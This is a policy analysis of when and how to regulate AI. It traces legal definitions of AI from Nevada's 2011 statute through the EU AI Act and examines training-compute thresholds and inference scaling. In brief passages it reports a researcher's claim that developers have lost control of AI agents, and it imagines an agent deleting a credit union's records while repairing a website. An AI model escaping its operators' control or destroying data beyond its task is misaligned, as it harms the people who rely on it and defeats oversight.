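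Schiff's monitors would mainly produce information, so the argument for process rules applies to them. Wiener also wants to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and training, and to block self-improving AI until strong safeguards exist. The case for these substantive rules rests on the possibility of irreversible harm, after which nobody could learn from the mistake and correct it.

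### Building revision into the law

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich think the choice between acting and waiting is false, because it assumes that legislators get only one attempt. Changing the rules as knowledge improves is "not an embarrassing bug but a crucial feature", they write in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026). They concede that rules tend to persist even when new evidence suggests a change, because agreement is hard to reach and institutions favour stability. They propose making learning a continuous part of a regulator's work.

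Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, also link the danger to how a rule is written. They associate prescriptive mandates in particular with freezing early assumptions, and note that other kinds of regulation can stimulate innovation. Six design tools come up most often, and each reduces legal certainty, democratic control or both.

Under a sunset clause, a law's supporters must find a majority to keep it, which reverses the default that critics complain about. Elected legislators remain in charge, though they may renew a law out of habit, as Congress did with its supposedly temporary ban on internet taxes. A minority that can block votes may also end a rule that works by preventing its renewal. Companies lose certainty as the expiry date approaches. A laboratory has little reason to buy equipment for a test that may stop being compulsory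 in two years, so a short sunset weakens the market for testing that early rules are supposed to create.

Mandatory review dates are gentler because officials must report on how a law is working while it stays in force. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act required the Commission to consider every year whether its lists of banned practices and high-risk uses needed changing. Reviews leave the legislature in control and disturb companies little, but they change nothing unless somebody acts on the report. Any revision also reopens earlier compromises. When the Commission announced its plan to amend the AI Act, civil society groups such as Access Now feared losing protections they had fought for, and commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the plan, according to The Regulatory Review.

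Delegated powers, such as the Commission's power to change the AI Act's compute threshold, are faster than legislation. But they let unelected officials decide which companies have legal duties, subject to any veto the legislature has kept. Companies can also become covered at a few months' notice.

Without such a power, officials may stretch the text through guidance. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" concerns AI systems and fits general-purpose models poorly. The Commission's guidelines therefore also count serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model or its physical infrastructure, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. The guidelines are not binding, so a developer cannot be sure a court would read the Act the same way.

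A dynamic reference, such as the one in Nevada's rules on self-driving cars, keeps a definition current without a vote. But it also means that an outside body, often a private committee that includes industry engineers, can change whom the law covers. Companies must follow the committee's work to know their duties. Some American state courts have refused to let legislatures adopt future versions of another body's rules, reasoning that this gives away lawmaking power.

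Legislators can also write laws that take effect when a stated event occurs. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes such triggers, along with duties that grow on a sliding scale. One set of policies would begin if AI led to large job losses, and another if employment grew. A ban on certain training data could begin when models reach a chosen benchmark score. Several AI companies have made voluntary promises of this kind, but these carry no penalties and do not cover every developer.

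Skladany argues that triggers give companies more certainty, because they know the next rule in advance. That holds only if the measure stays meaningful. A benchmark chosen today may be a poor measure of danger in five years, and a developer facing a ban above a certain score has a reason to score below it. Triggers keep the decision with elected legislators, but require them to vote on circumstances they have not yet seen. Skladany replies that legislators can always amend the law, but this assumes that laws are easy to correct, which critics doubt.

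The last tool is to regulate uses instead of techniques. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, point out that hiring software has a definite task that an auditor can test it against. A general-purpose model may write children's stories in one product and computer code in another. Those products share little except technical properties such as size and training compute, which are often poor guides to harm. A rule against discriminatory hiring software can outlast several generations of models because its wording does not depend on how the software works.

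Rules on uses are broad, however, so companies may not know what counts as adequate care until a regulator or court tells them. Such rules can also miss harm that occurs before anyone uses a model, such as when researchers and developers lose control of AI agents, which Schiff says has happened.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, goes further, arguing in Fortune (2026) that no certificate issued before release can anticipate tools that do not yet exist. The alternative is rules about outcomes and responsibility, with continuous evaluation of systems in use. This approach could adapt well, but it would give developers less advance assurance than a one-time approval does.

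### Where the three views part

The views make different predictions about six questions that the history of actual rules can help to answer.

| Question | Early rules lock in mistakes | Early rules make development safer | Design matters more than timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do legislators revise their definitions? | Flawed wording lasts for years and other legislatures copy it | Lawmakers correct the wording as enforcement exposes problems | Wording changes where the law names an outside standard or an agency to update it |
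| Does anybody update the numbers? | Limits stay put while ordinary models pass them | Regulators raise or replace limits as data arrive | Limits move where an agency has the power to move them |
| Does an old regime keep up? | Revisions are rare, and established firms resist them | Regulators gain skill with experience and revise more readily | Guidance and standards keep up, while statutes lag |
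| Do rules survive to apply? | Legislators may fix a law before companies pay to comply, but seldom afterwards | Most rules take effect, so that learning can begin | Legislators postpone duties that depend on missing standards |
| Do tests result? | Companies buy paperwork based on outdated methods | New methods, laboratories and public data follow the duty | Tests appear where the law says who must test, for what, and who sees the results |
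| Do developers behave differently? | Small firms withdraw and large ones absorb the cost | Developers test more, and sometimes delay or change a release | Behaviour changes where duties are specific and an authority enforces them |

Some outcomes fit both views. If an agency raises a threshold in good time, defenders of early rules can call it learning, while those who think design matters more can credit the agency's power to update the rule. Other outcomes are better tests. If a long-standing rule with no updating mechanism were corrected promptly, that would count against both the design view and the lock-in view. If officials had the power to update a number but let it go out of date, that would count against the idea that good drafting is enough.

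## How legal definitions of AI have changed since 2011

Nevada's first legal definition of AI lasted two years. *NRS 482A.020* (Nevada Revised Statutes, 2011) defined AI as using computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". The same act described an autonomous vehicle as one that uses AI, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself, so this vague definition helped determine which cars the new rules covered.

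Carmakers wanted a clearer definition. In March 2013 a representative of the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers told a state senate committee that a new bill, SB 313, drew on regulations that Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles had since written and newer laws in Florida and California. A colleague said the bill would exclude features already on sale, such as driver assistance and emergency braking, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2013).

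The Nevada bill introduced the term "autonomous technology", meaning technology that can drive a vehicle "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". The definition, recorded in *NRS 482A.025* of the Nevada Revised Statutes (2014), excluded features such as blind-spot detection and lane keeping unless together they let the car drive itself.

The 2011 definition of AI disappeared at the same time, although the contents pages of *Chapter 482A* of the Nevada Revised Statutes misleadingly still listed it in 2013 and 2015. Both pages also list a definition of "sensors", but the 2015 entry for that section, *NRS 482A.050*, contains only a note that chapter 377 of the 2013 statutes (SB 313) repealed it.

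The clause that introduces the chapter's definitions also supports 2013 as the year legislators removed the AI definition. They have amended that clause only in 2013 and 2017, according to the current *Chapter 482A* (2025), and the version they amended in 2017 no longer mentioned the AI section, so they must have removed the mention in 2013. The governor approved SB 313 on 2 June 2013 and it took effect on 1 July, according to the Nevada Legislature's *SB313* (2013). The headings in later codes are left over from before the change.

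The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) replaced the new term too, adopting the vocabulary of J3016, a document from the engineering body SAE International that grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. Nevada now defines an autonomous vehicle as one designed for level 3, where the car drives but a person must be ready to take over, or for level 4 or 5, where no one has to be ready.

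Nevada law uses the 30 September 2016 edition of SAE's J3016, or a later version that the Department of Motor Vehicles approves by regulation. SAE revised the document in 2018 and 2021, but a new edition does not change Nevada's definition until the Department approves it. This keeps a private committee from changing state law by itself, but it also causes some delay.

### Two definitions in Washington and one from the OECD

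Congress wrote its first definition of AI for the Pentagon, in the defence authorisation act that became law on 13 August 2018. Its five parts cover:

1. systems that work in unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or that learn from data;
2. systems that solve tasks requiring human-like abilities such as perception or planning;
3. systems designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks;
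4. techniques, including machine learning, meant to approximate a cognitive task;
5. systems designed to act rationally in pursuit of goals.

*Defining Technologies of Our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook of legal definitions, traces the fifth part of the definition to a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The Pentagon needed a common term for planning and budgeting, and a broad one suited that purpose. Its breadth also let officials and contractors label ordinary software as AI to attract money ("AI washing").

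In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of rich democracies, adopted a non-binding recommendation that defined an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect its surroundings. The definition did not compare AI with human thought or name any technique.

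Congress copied most of the OECD's definition of AI into the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. It left out the line about varying levels of autonomy and added that an AI system must perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into a model through automated analysis, and use the model to work out options. These three steps came from a longer description by an OECD expert group, which also allowed for models that people build by hand.

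The OECD revised its definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. It added "content" to the list of outputs and replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives". It also required that the system infer from its input how to produce an output. The new wording fits systems that learn their goals from examples or feedback instead of having them written down.

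Critics of the revision include Margaret Mitchell, a machine learning researcher who writes in the same handbook. Mitchell finds the phrase "implicit objectives" unclear, objects that the change leaves out the human developers, and thinks the word "infers" encourages people to imagine a thinking machine. On this reading, the definition covers a physics-based weather forecast, which few people call AI, but leaves it unclear whether rule-based programs count, such as the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, which researchers have always called AI.

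| Text | Whose objectives | Outputs | Further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Varying autonomy |
| US act of 2020 | Human-defined | The same three | Perceives, models automatically, infers options |
| EU draft, 2021 | Human-defined | The same three, plus content | Built with a listed technique |
| OECD, 2023 | Explicit or implicit | The same four | Infers from input; autonomy and adaptiveness vary |
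| Colorado, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | The same four | Infers from input |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | The same four | Infers from input; some autonomy; may adapt |

### The EU drops its list of techniques

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it defined AI partly by how engineers build it. Software counted only if its developers had used a technique listed in an annex. The list covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods (such as expert systems that apply rules collected from specialists), and a third group made up of statistical approaches, search and optimisation. A great deal of ordinary software uses techniques from the third group.

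The draft also gave the Commission power to update the annex by delegated act. The Commission had therefore foreseen that a list of techniques would become outdated.

The Council of the EU and the European Parliament each rewrote the definition in the proposed AI Act. In December 2022 the Council dropped statistical approaches from the listed techniques and required that a system "infers" how to reach its objectives. In June 2023 Parliament removed the techniques from the definition and used the phrase "explicit or implicit objectives", five months before the OECD adopted it. Parliament and the OECD knew of each other's work, so each probably borrowed from the other. The final Act combined the Council's and Parliament's ideas in words very close to the OECD's.

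When the EU dropped the annex, it replaced a narrow definition that officials could update with a general one that only a new law can change. This is reasonable if the general wording still fits as the technology changes, but it leaves guidance as the only quick way to deal with doubtful cases.

The European Commission issued guidelines on the AI Act's definition of AI in February 2025, days after the Act's first prohibitions took effect. The guidelines split the definition into seven elements and treat inference as the one that separates AI from simpler software. Under the guidelines, a system can be AI without learning after release, because the definition includes adaptation only as something a system "may" do. They also exclude four kinds of software: tools for mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics such as a chess program that searches moves by fixed rules,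 and simple predictions such as forecasting from a historical average.

The guidelines leave some doubt about which systems the EU's AI Act covers. One passage appears to exclude linear and logistic regression, statistical methods that fit a formula to past data. But banks have long used logistic regression to score borrowers, and the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. The guidelines tell companies to judge each system on its features, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

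### Why general-purpose models needed their own category

The more serious gap in the 2021 draft was that it assigned most duties according to a system's intended purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring, and a large language model has no single purpose. Such a model easily met the draft's definition of AI, since it was built with machine learning and produced content, but its developer could sell access to thousands of businesses without owing any of the high-risk duties.

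A small company that built a hiring tool on top of the model would owe all of these duties, including documenting training data it had never seen. Wang and Barocas explain that a company can fine-tune a finished model, meaning train it further for a particular task, without knowing how the original developer built it. The original developer need not know what others will do with the model. A developer of an older predictive system usually had to build a new model for each new task, so one company held most of the relevant facts.

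Governments noticed the problem about a year before ChatGPT appeared. Slovenia, which chaired the Council's negotiations in late 2021, proposed that offering a general-purpose system should not by itself bring anyone under the Act. France took over the chair and reversed this in 2022. The Council's position of 6 December 2022, adopted six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, applied some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems and left the Commission to work out the details later.

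Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed separate duties for developers of "foundation models", Stanford University's term for large models that others build on. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation instead. The December compromise created the category of general-purpose AI model, with lighter duties for most such models and heavier ones for the most powerful.

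Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality". This is hard to apply without a number, and the Commission later supplied a threshold based on training compute.

This history partly supports both sides of the timing debate. A category in the 2021 draft went out of date before the draft became law, as critics of early legislation would expect. But three years of negotiation gave legislators time to fix the category. Had they passed the draft within a year, companies would have been complying with a law that barely covered the most important new products, and fixing it would have required an amendment.

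### Technique, capability or decision

Legislators have defined AI in three main ways. One is to list techniques, as the annex to the EU's 2021 draft AI Act did. This is appealing because an engineer can usually say which methods a product uses. But a list can miss new methods, and it covers trivial uses of old ones.

The OECD's definition and those based on it describe what AI systems can do rather than the methods they use. They need fewer updates because they automatically cover new methods that make predictions or produce text. However, they leave borderline cases uncertain because they rely on words such as "infers" and "autonomy" to distinguish AI from other software.

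The third approach defines a system by the decisions it affects. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2019 that never passed, covered any computational process that makes or assists a decision affecting consumers, whatever technique it uses. Adams and colleagues point out that this wording did not need updating for generative AI, whereas the OECD had to revise its own definition. The approach influenced draft privacy rules in California and the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025.

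The scope of Colorado's 2024 act depended on both what a system could do and what decisions it was used for. The act used the OECD's broad wording for "AI system" but placed its main duties on systems involved in consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. It also exempted calculators, spell-checkers, video games and similar tools unless they made such decisions. Legislators have since replaced "high-risk AI" with "automated decision-making technology".

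### An agent and a spreadsheet

Suppose a credit union screens loan applicants with a spreadsheet. It gives 30 points for a steady job, 40 for an income above a set level and 30 for no missed payments, and it marks anyone below 60 "refer to manager". The manager chose these numbers. An applicant with a steady job and a clean record but a low income scores 60 and passes.

In 2026 the manager gives the same work to an AI agent and tells it to clear the queue of applications. The agent reads payslips, emails applicants for missing documents, looks up employers and writes a recommendation on each case, without instructions on which steps to take.

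A second test case is a version of the spreadsheet in which the manager replaces the hand-picked weights with weights from a regression on 5,000 past loans.

| Definition | AI agent | Spreadsheet, hand-picked weights | Spreadsheet, weights from a regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU draft, 2021 (technique) | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| US act of 2020 (capability) | Yes, on the natural reading | No | Arguably |
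| EU AI Act, 2024, with the 2025 guidelines (capability) | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act bill, 2019 (decision) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The regression falls within the EU draft's annex because it is a statistical approach. The hand-picked weights would count only if a regulator treated a manager's rules of thumb as a knowledge-based method.

The US act of 2020 gives a similar result for a different reason. Both spreadsheets meet the first sentence of its definition because they produce recommendations for a human-defined objective. The simple spreadsheet fails the second sentence because nothing in it builds a model automatically. The regression spreadsheet does build one, although it is a stretch to say that a spreadsheet perceives an environment.

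The simple version falls outside the final EU Act, both because the preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people and because the 2025 guidelines classify standard spreadsheets without AI features as basic data processing. The guidelines also appear to exclude the regression, although it may affect applicants as much as a more complex model would.

The decision-based 2019 bill covers all three tools because each helps decide who gets a loan. If the credit union then asks the agent to repair its website, the three other definitions still cover the agent, but the 2019 bill does not, even if the agent deletes every member's records while working. A law about decisions protects people from unfair treatment by any software, but it does little about an agent that causes damage in some other way.

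The phrase "human-defined objectives" causes a smaller problem. The manager's instruction is a human-defined objective, so the agent fits the 2020 wording even though it chose its own steps. But if the agent starts a second agent and writes its instructions, a lawyer could argue that no human defined the second agent's objective and that it falls outside the act. A court would probably accept the reply that the two agents form one system working for the manager.

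### Did the old wording stay, and did it hurt anyone?

The record of revisions is mixed, and it divides in an interesting way.

| Definition | Became effective | First substantive revision | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, "artificial intelligence" | 2011 | 2013, after two years | Statute |
| Nevada, "autonomous technology" | 2013 | 2017, after four years | Statute |
| Nevada, reference to J3016 | 2017 | None in the statute by April 2026 | The Department may approve new editions |
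| US defence act | August 2018 | None by March 2026, after seven and a half years | Only Congress can amend it |
| OECD (non-binding) | May 2019 | November 2023, after four and a half years | Agreement among member governments |
| US act of 2020 | January 2021 | None by March 2026, after five years | Only Congress can amend it |

Nevada's first two definitions determined which vehicles the rules covered, so companies and officials had a reason to complain about them. Legislators corrected both through ordinary statutes, without an expiry date or delegated power prompting them to act. Carmakers asked for the first correction, whereas the lock-in theory predicts that established firms will defend a rule they already comply with. However, this evidence comes from one small state regulating a young industry, when few companies had spent much on compliance.

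The two federal definitions mostly served to organise government work. A flaw in them did little harm, and nobody pressed Congress to fix it. The failure to fix it is at least as consistent with neglect of a minor problem as with ossification.

The critics' case is strongest where later rules copied an earlier definition. Adams and colleagues report that Presidents Biden and Trump together used the 2020 definition in six executive orders from 2023 to 2025, and that several states had passed laws with similar wording by November 2025. Trump's January 2025 order adopted the 2020 definition more than a year after the OECD had dropped the phrase "human-defined objectives". Only one of nine executive orders on AI, issued by Biden, defined generative AI separately, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

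Congress reused the 2018 definition in a 2022 act on federal agencies' use of AI, and the White House budget office cited it in an April 2025 memorandum. The handbook calls both references mistaken, though the budget office was partly carrying out the 2022 act and had reason to follow its terms. The office had already narrowed the definition in 2024 guidance, telling agencies that it does not cover systems that only follow rules written by people.

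In 2025 Nevada again wrote a definition of AI into state law, this time for emergencies. The Nevada Legislature's *AB 325* (2025), which the governor signed on 30 May, forbids public utilities from relying solely on AI to decide whether to cut off service in a disaster. Its definition uses "human-defined objectives", a phrase the OECD had dropped 18 months earlier. Because this definition sets the scope of a duty on companies, a gap in it could matter.

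There is much less evidence of actual harm. Nathan Walker, who wrote the handbook's chapter on the 2020 act, warns that readers could take the act to exclude generative AI or agents that set their own goals, and urges Congress to replace it. He cites no case in which a company escaped a duty or an agency lacked authority because of the wording. Mark Dalton, who wrote the chapter on the 2018 definition, says applying budget language to regulation has proved problematic, but he gives no example either.

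Experts also disagree about whether the old phrase, "human-defined objectives", is a mistake. Walker would keep it but lengthen it to "direct or indirect human-defined objectives", because it reminds readers that people are responsible for these systems. Mitchell criticises the OECD for deleting the human role. If Congress had promptly copied the 2023 revision, it would have added the word "content" to its definition, but also the disputed words "implicit" and "infers".

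Courts have barely interpreted the 2018 definition, according to Dalton. They could still read a weak phrase in a way that causes problems, and since *Loper Bright* agencies have had less power to prevent that by reinterpreting the text.

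## Compute thresholds: how fast they date and who can change them

A phrase like "significant generality" leaves developers unsure whether a law covers them, so lawmakers have paired such phrases with numbers. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission (2025) describes these as risks specific to the most advanced models that can have a significant impact on the EU market. American rules have mostly used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Numbers are easier to apply than phrases, and it is easier to tell when they are out of date, because anyone who can estimate training compute can count the models above and below them.

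### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Lawmakers wanted to pick out potentially dangerous models before release, when there is little evidence of what a model can do. Training compute suits that purpose because a developer has to plan it in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), adds that outsiders can check the figure. For instance, a cloud provider knows roughly how much computing a customer used without seeing the model. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and most small companies.

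A language model's training compute is roughly six times its number of parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) times the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and the step that then corrects the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Another method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of top speed they achieved, usually 20–60%. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically agree within a factor of two.

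Compute also has to predict what a model can do. Under Recital 111, in the AI Act's preamble, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risks. Across 231 language models, larger training runs clearly went with better next-token prediction, which is good evidence that compute predicts general ability. But regulators worry about particular abilities, such as hacking, and Erben and colleagues find that compute is an unreliable guide to performance on any single task. They still prefer compute because every other measure available before release does worse.

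### Who can change each number

The Act sets the EU's threshold at 10^25, but the Commission can change it by delegated act, subject to a veto by Parliament or the Council. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* directs the Commission to do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons.

The EU uses a lower figure to decide which models count as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set it at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate text, speech, images or video. An earlier draft used 10^22, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general-purpose AI guidelines*. The Commission raised the figure tenfold within a few months without a vote, because guidance doesn't require one. The guidelines also set a relative limit, under which a company that modifies someone else's model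 takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used for the original.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. On paper no other threshold was easier to keep current, but a president could revoke the order as easily as amend it. President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, less than 15 months after it was issued. The next month Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP, though the order had also covered models still in training.

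California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also uses a threshold of 10^26, and counts the compute from any training the developer later adds to an existing model. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Only the legislature can change these figures, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest developers, was signed in December 2025 with the same 10^26 threshold. Changing that threshold would ordinarily take another act.

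| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Who can change it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | The Commission, by delegated act | Unchanged in the text of July 2026 |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 | The Commission, by reissuing them | The draft said 10^22 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biology | The Commerce Department | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
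| US export rule on advanced models, January 2025 | 10^26 | The Commerce Department, by regulation | The department said in May 2025 that it would rescind it |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | The legislature, with yearly advice | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | The legislature | Signed in December 2025 |

### How far a fixed line falls behind

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, a fixed threshold falls another factor of ten behind the leaders about every 17 months, or every 15 to 20 months across the interval.

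Negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model of that year, had taken about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold was a fifth of the largest training run. Fivefold annual growth from that point gives the following path:

| Date | Largest run, if growth is fivefold a year | The EU threshold as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 1/5 |
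| December 2024 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1/25 |
| December 2025 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 1/125 |
| December 2026 | 6.25 × 10^27 | 1/625 |

The early part of this trend fits the evidence. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 after a training run of about 5 × 10^26, close to the 6 × 10^26 the trend predicts for that month. But Grok 4 was still the largest known run in Epoch AI's summary of September 2026, when the trend would have reached 4 × 10^27. Growth may have slowed, or the leading companies may publish too little for anyone to estimate their newest models. The EU threshold is now a fiftieth of the largest known run.

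The number of models above a compute threshold matters more to a regulator with limited staff. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025 and two had passed 10^26, and it forecasts both counts for the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately forecasts the number above 10^26.

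| Forecast | Line | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's run from a scenario in which investment stalls to one in which it booms.

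Kumar and Manning started with the total computing power available for AI. They used a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, averaging one estimate of 3.4-fold with the 6.3-fold suggested by the historical record and giving the lower figure three times the weight. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017–2023.

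That pattern explains why the counts accelerate. Each year, the models in each tenfold size band used about ten times as much compute in total as those in the band below, so each band had about the same number of models. When the largest run grows tenfold, one more full band of models sits above any fixed threshold. If the threshold moved with the largest run, the number of models above it would stay about the same. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 new models a year will fall within a factor of ten of the largest run, a number they expect to stay roughly stable until 2028.

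Their counts do not directly show how many companies will have legal duties. The forecast relies on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones. But some of the models it includes will never go on sale in Europe, and the AI Act may not treat video generators as general-purpose models.

Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 models above the EU's threshold and 22 more that might be. It includes no model released after mid-2025, and models do not leave such a list, so the total today must be higher, though it is hard to say by how much. The JRC study's projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

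Even the count of 33 is uncertain, because nine of the models have estimates below 2 × 10^25 and standard methods can differ by a factor of two. When developers disclose little, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores, a method that had an average error of 2.2-fold when checked on models with known compute. Epoch AI's *Large-scale AI models* gives wider margins for its labels. "Confident" estimates may be off by a factor of three, "likely" ones by ten and "speculative" ones by 30. A developer knows its own figure much better, and has to notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold.

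The 33 models also come from only 12 developers, ranging from giants such as Google, Meta and ByteDance to start-ups such as France's Mistral and America's Inflection. Growth in the number of models therefore overstates growth in the number of regulated companies. It is a better measure of the workload of the Commission's AI Office, which would have to assess each model.

Models will probably pass California's threshold about as quickly as they passed the EU's. When SB 53 became law, its 10^26 threshold was a fifth of the largest known training run, the same ratio as the EU's in December 2023. The EU had about 30 models above its threshold 16 months after agreeing on it, and Epoch AI's central forecast is that about 30 will be above California's by the start of 2027, 15 months after the governor signed the bill. This supports Dickinson and Frazier's warning that such laws will eventually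 cover many more models than their sponsors had in mind, although California's revenue test spares small firms its heavier duties.

### Thinking time that the number leaves out

Raising the threshold on schedule would not fix the other fault, which is that training compute doesn't count the compute used for inference (running the finished model). Reasoning models improve their answers by doing more inference on each question.

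*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute. By this rule, 10,000 times the usual inference, or four tenfold increases, is equivalent to 10^2.8 times the training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, would then perform as if trained with about 10^26.8 FLOP. It would fall below the threshold despite performing like a model trained with about 60 times the threshold amount.

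Ord, a researcher at Oxford, notes limits to this argument. Many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference does not help, though OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much as the company's smallest reasoning model. Extra inference also helps most on long problems and on those with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

Ord wrote when reports suggested that larger training runs were no longer producing the expected gains, and he considered a future in which nearly all growth in compute went to inference after release. Developers have instead increased compute for both training and inference. Under the AI Act's preamble, all compute used to improve a model before release counts toward the threshold, including compute for fine-tuning and for producing artificial training data. This covers the roughly 20% of R1's compute that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used for the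 later training that taught the model to reason.

The gap is widest for smaller models. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o1 and o3 passed 10^25 in training, so the threshold covers them regardless of what happens after training. The cheaper versions, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, probably did not. DeepSeek's R1 is not among the 33 models on Epoch AI's list either, though its abilities surprised much of the industry in January 2025.

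No major threshold yet covers inference. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the AI Act, the revoked American order and the UK's emerging non-statutory code, and found that none attached a duty to inference. California's definition also counts only training. Ansari lists other ways to keep a powerful model below a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller existing model or reusing parts of one, but inference differs because it needs no additional training.

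Legislators could add inference to the total, but the result would then depend on how each customer used the model. The same product might be exempt for writing emails and regulated for working on a proof for a week. Ord instead suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 for models that have learned to benefit from long reasoning. This would lose some of the simplicity that made compute attractive, since someone would have to decide which models qualify. Ansari would keep thresholds as a first screen and add controls on deployed systems, and finds that 15 of 20 possible mechanisms already have commercial technology behind them, though far fewer would hold up against a company determined to evade them.

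### The EU's attempt to update its number

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold even before the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that they hoped to ease the burden on local firms. Mistral stood to benefit, since Epoch AI estimates its two largest listed models at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded both. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers and a prominent advocate of regulation, also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and wanted to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital law.

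The JRC had meanwhile gathered 15 outside experts to advise on the rules for general-purpose models. Their studies proposed several replacements for the existing compute threshold. The Commission published the studies in October 2025 without adopting their views.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. They thought the law should cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 already captured older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. On Epoch AI's list, only Grok-3 and, less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have numerical estimates above 10^26. In mid-2025 the higher threshold might have covered too few models. Epoch AI forecast 10 models above it by 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027, which implies that it would have covered the intended number for about a year.

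Raising the threshold tenfold gains only 17 months at the current growth rate of compute, and the formal steps of a delegated act take four to seven of those months. Erben and colleagues therefore also suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year. Each review would have to allow for compute doubling before the next one.

They also suggested tying the threshold to the largest known run, for example at a tenth of its size. This would keep the number of models above the threshold steady without repeated votes or consultations, but it depends on what companies disclose. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in September 2026, so the formula would have given 5 × 10^25, half of what the same study had recommended a year earlier. A developer's duties would also change whenever a rival announced a bigger model, which would make planning harder.

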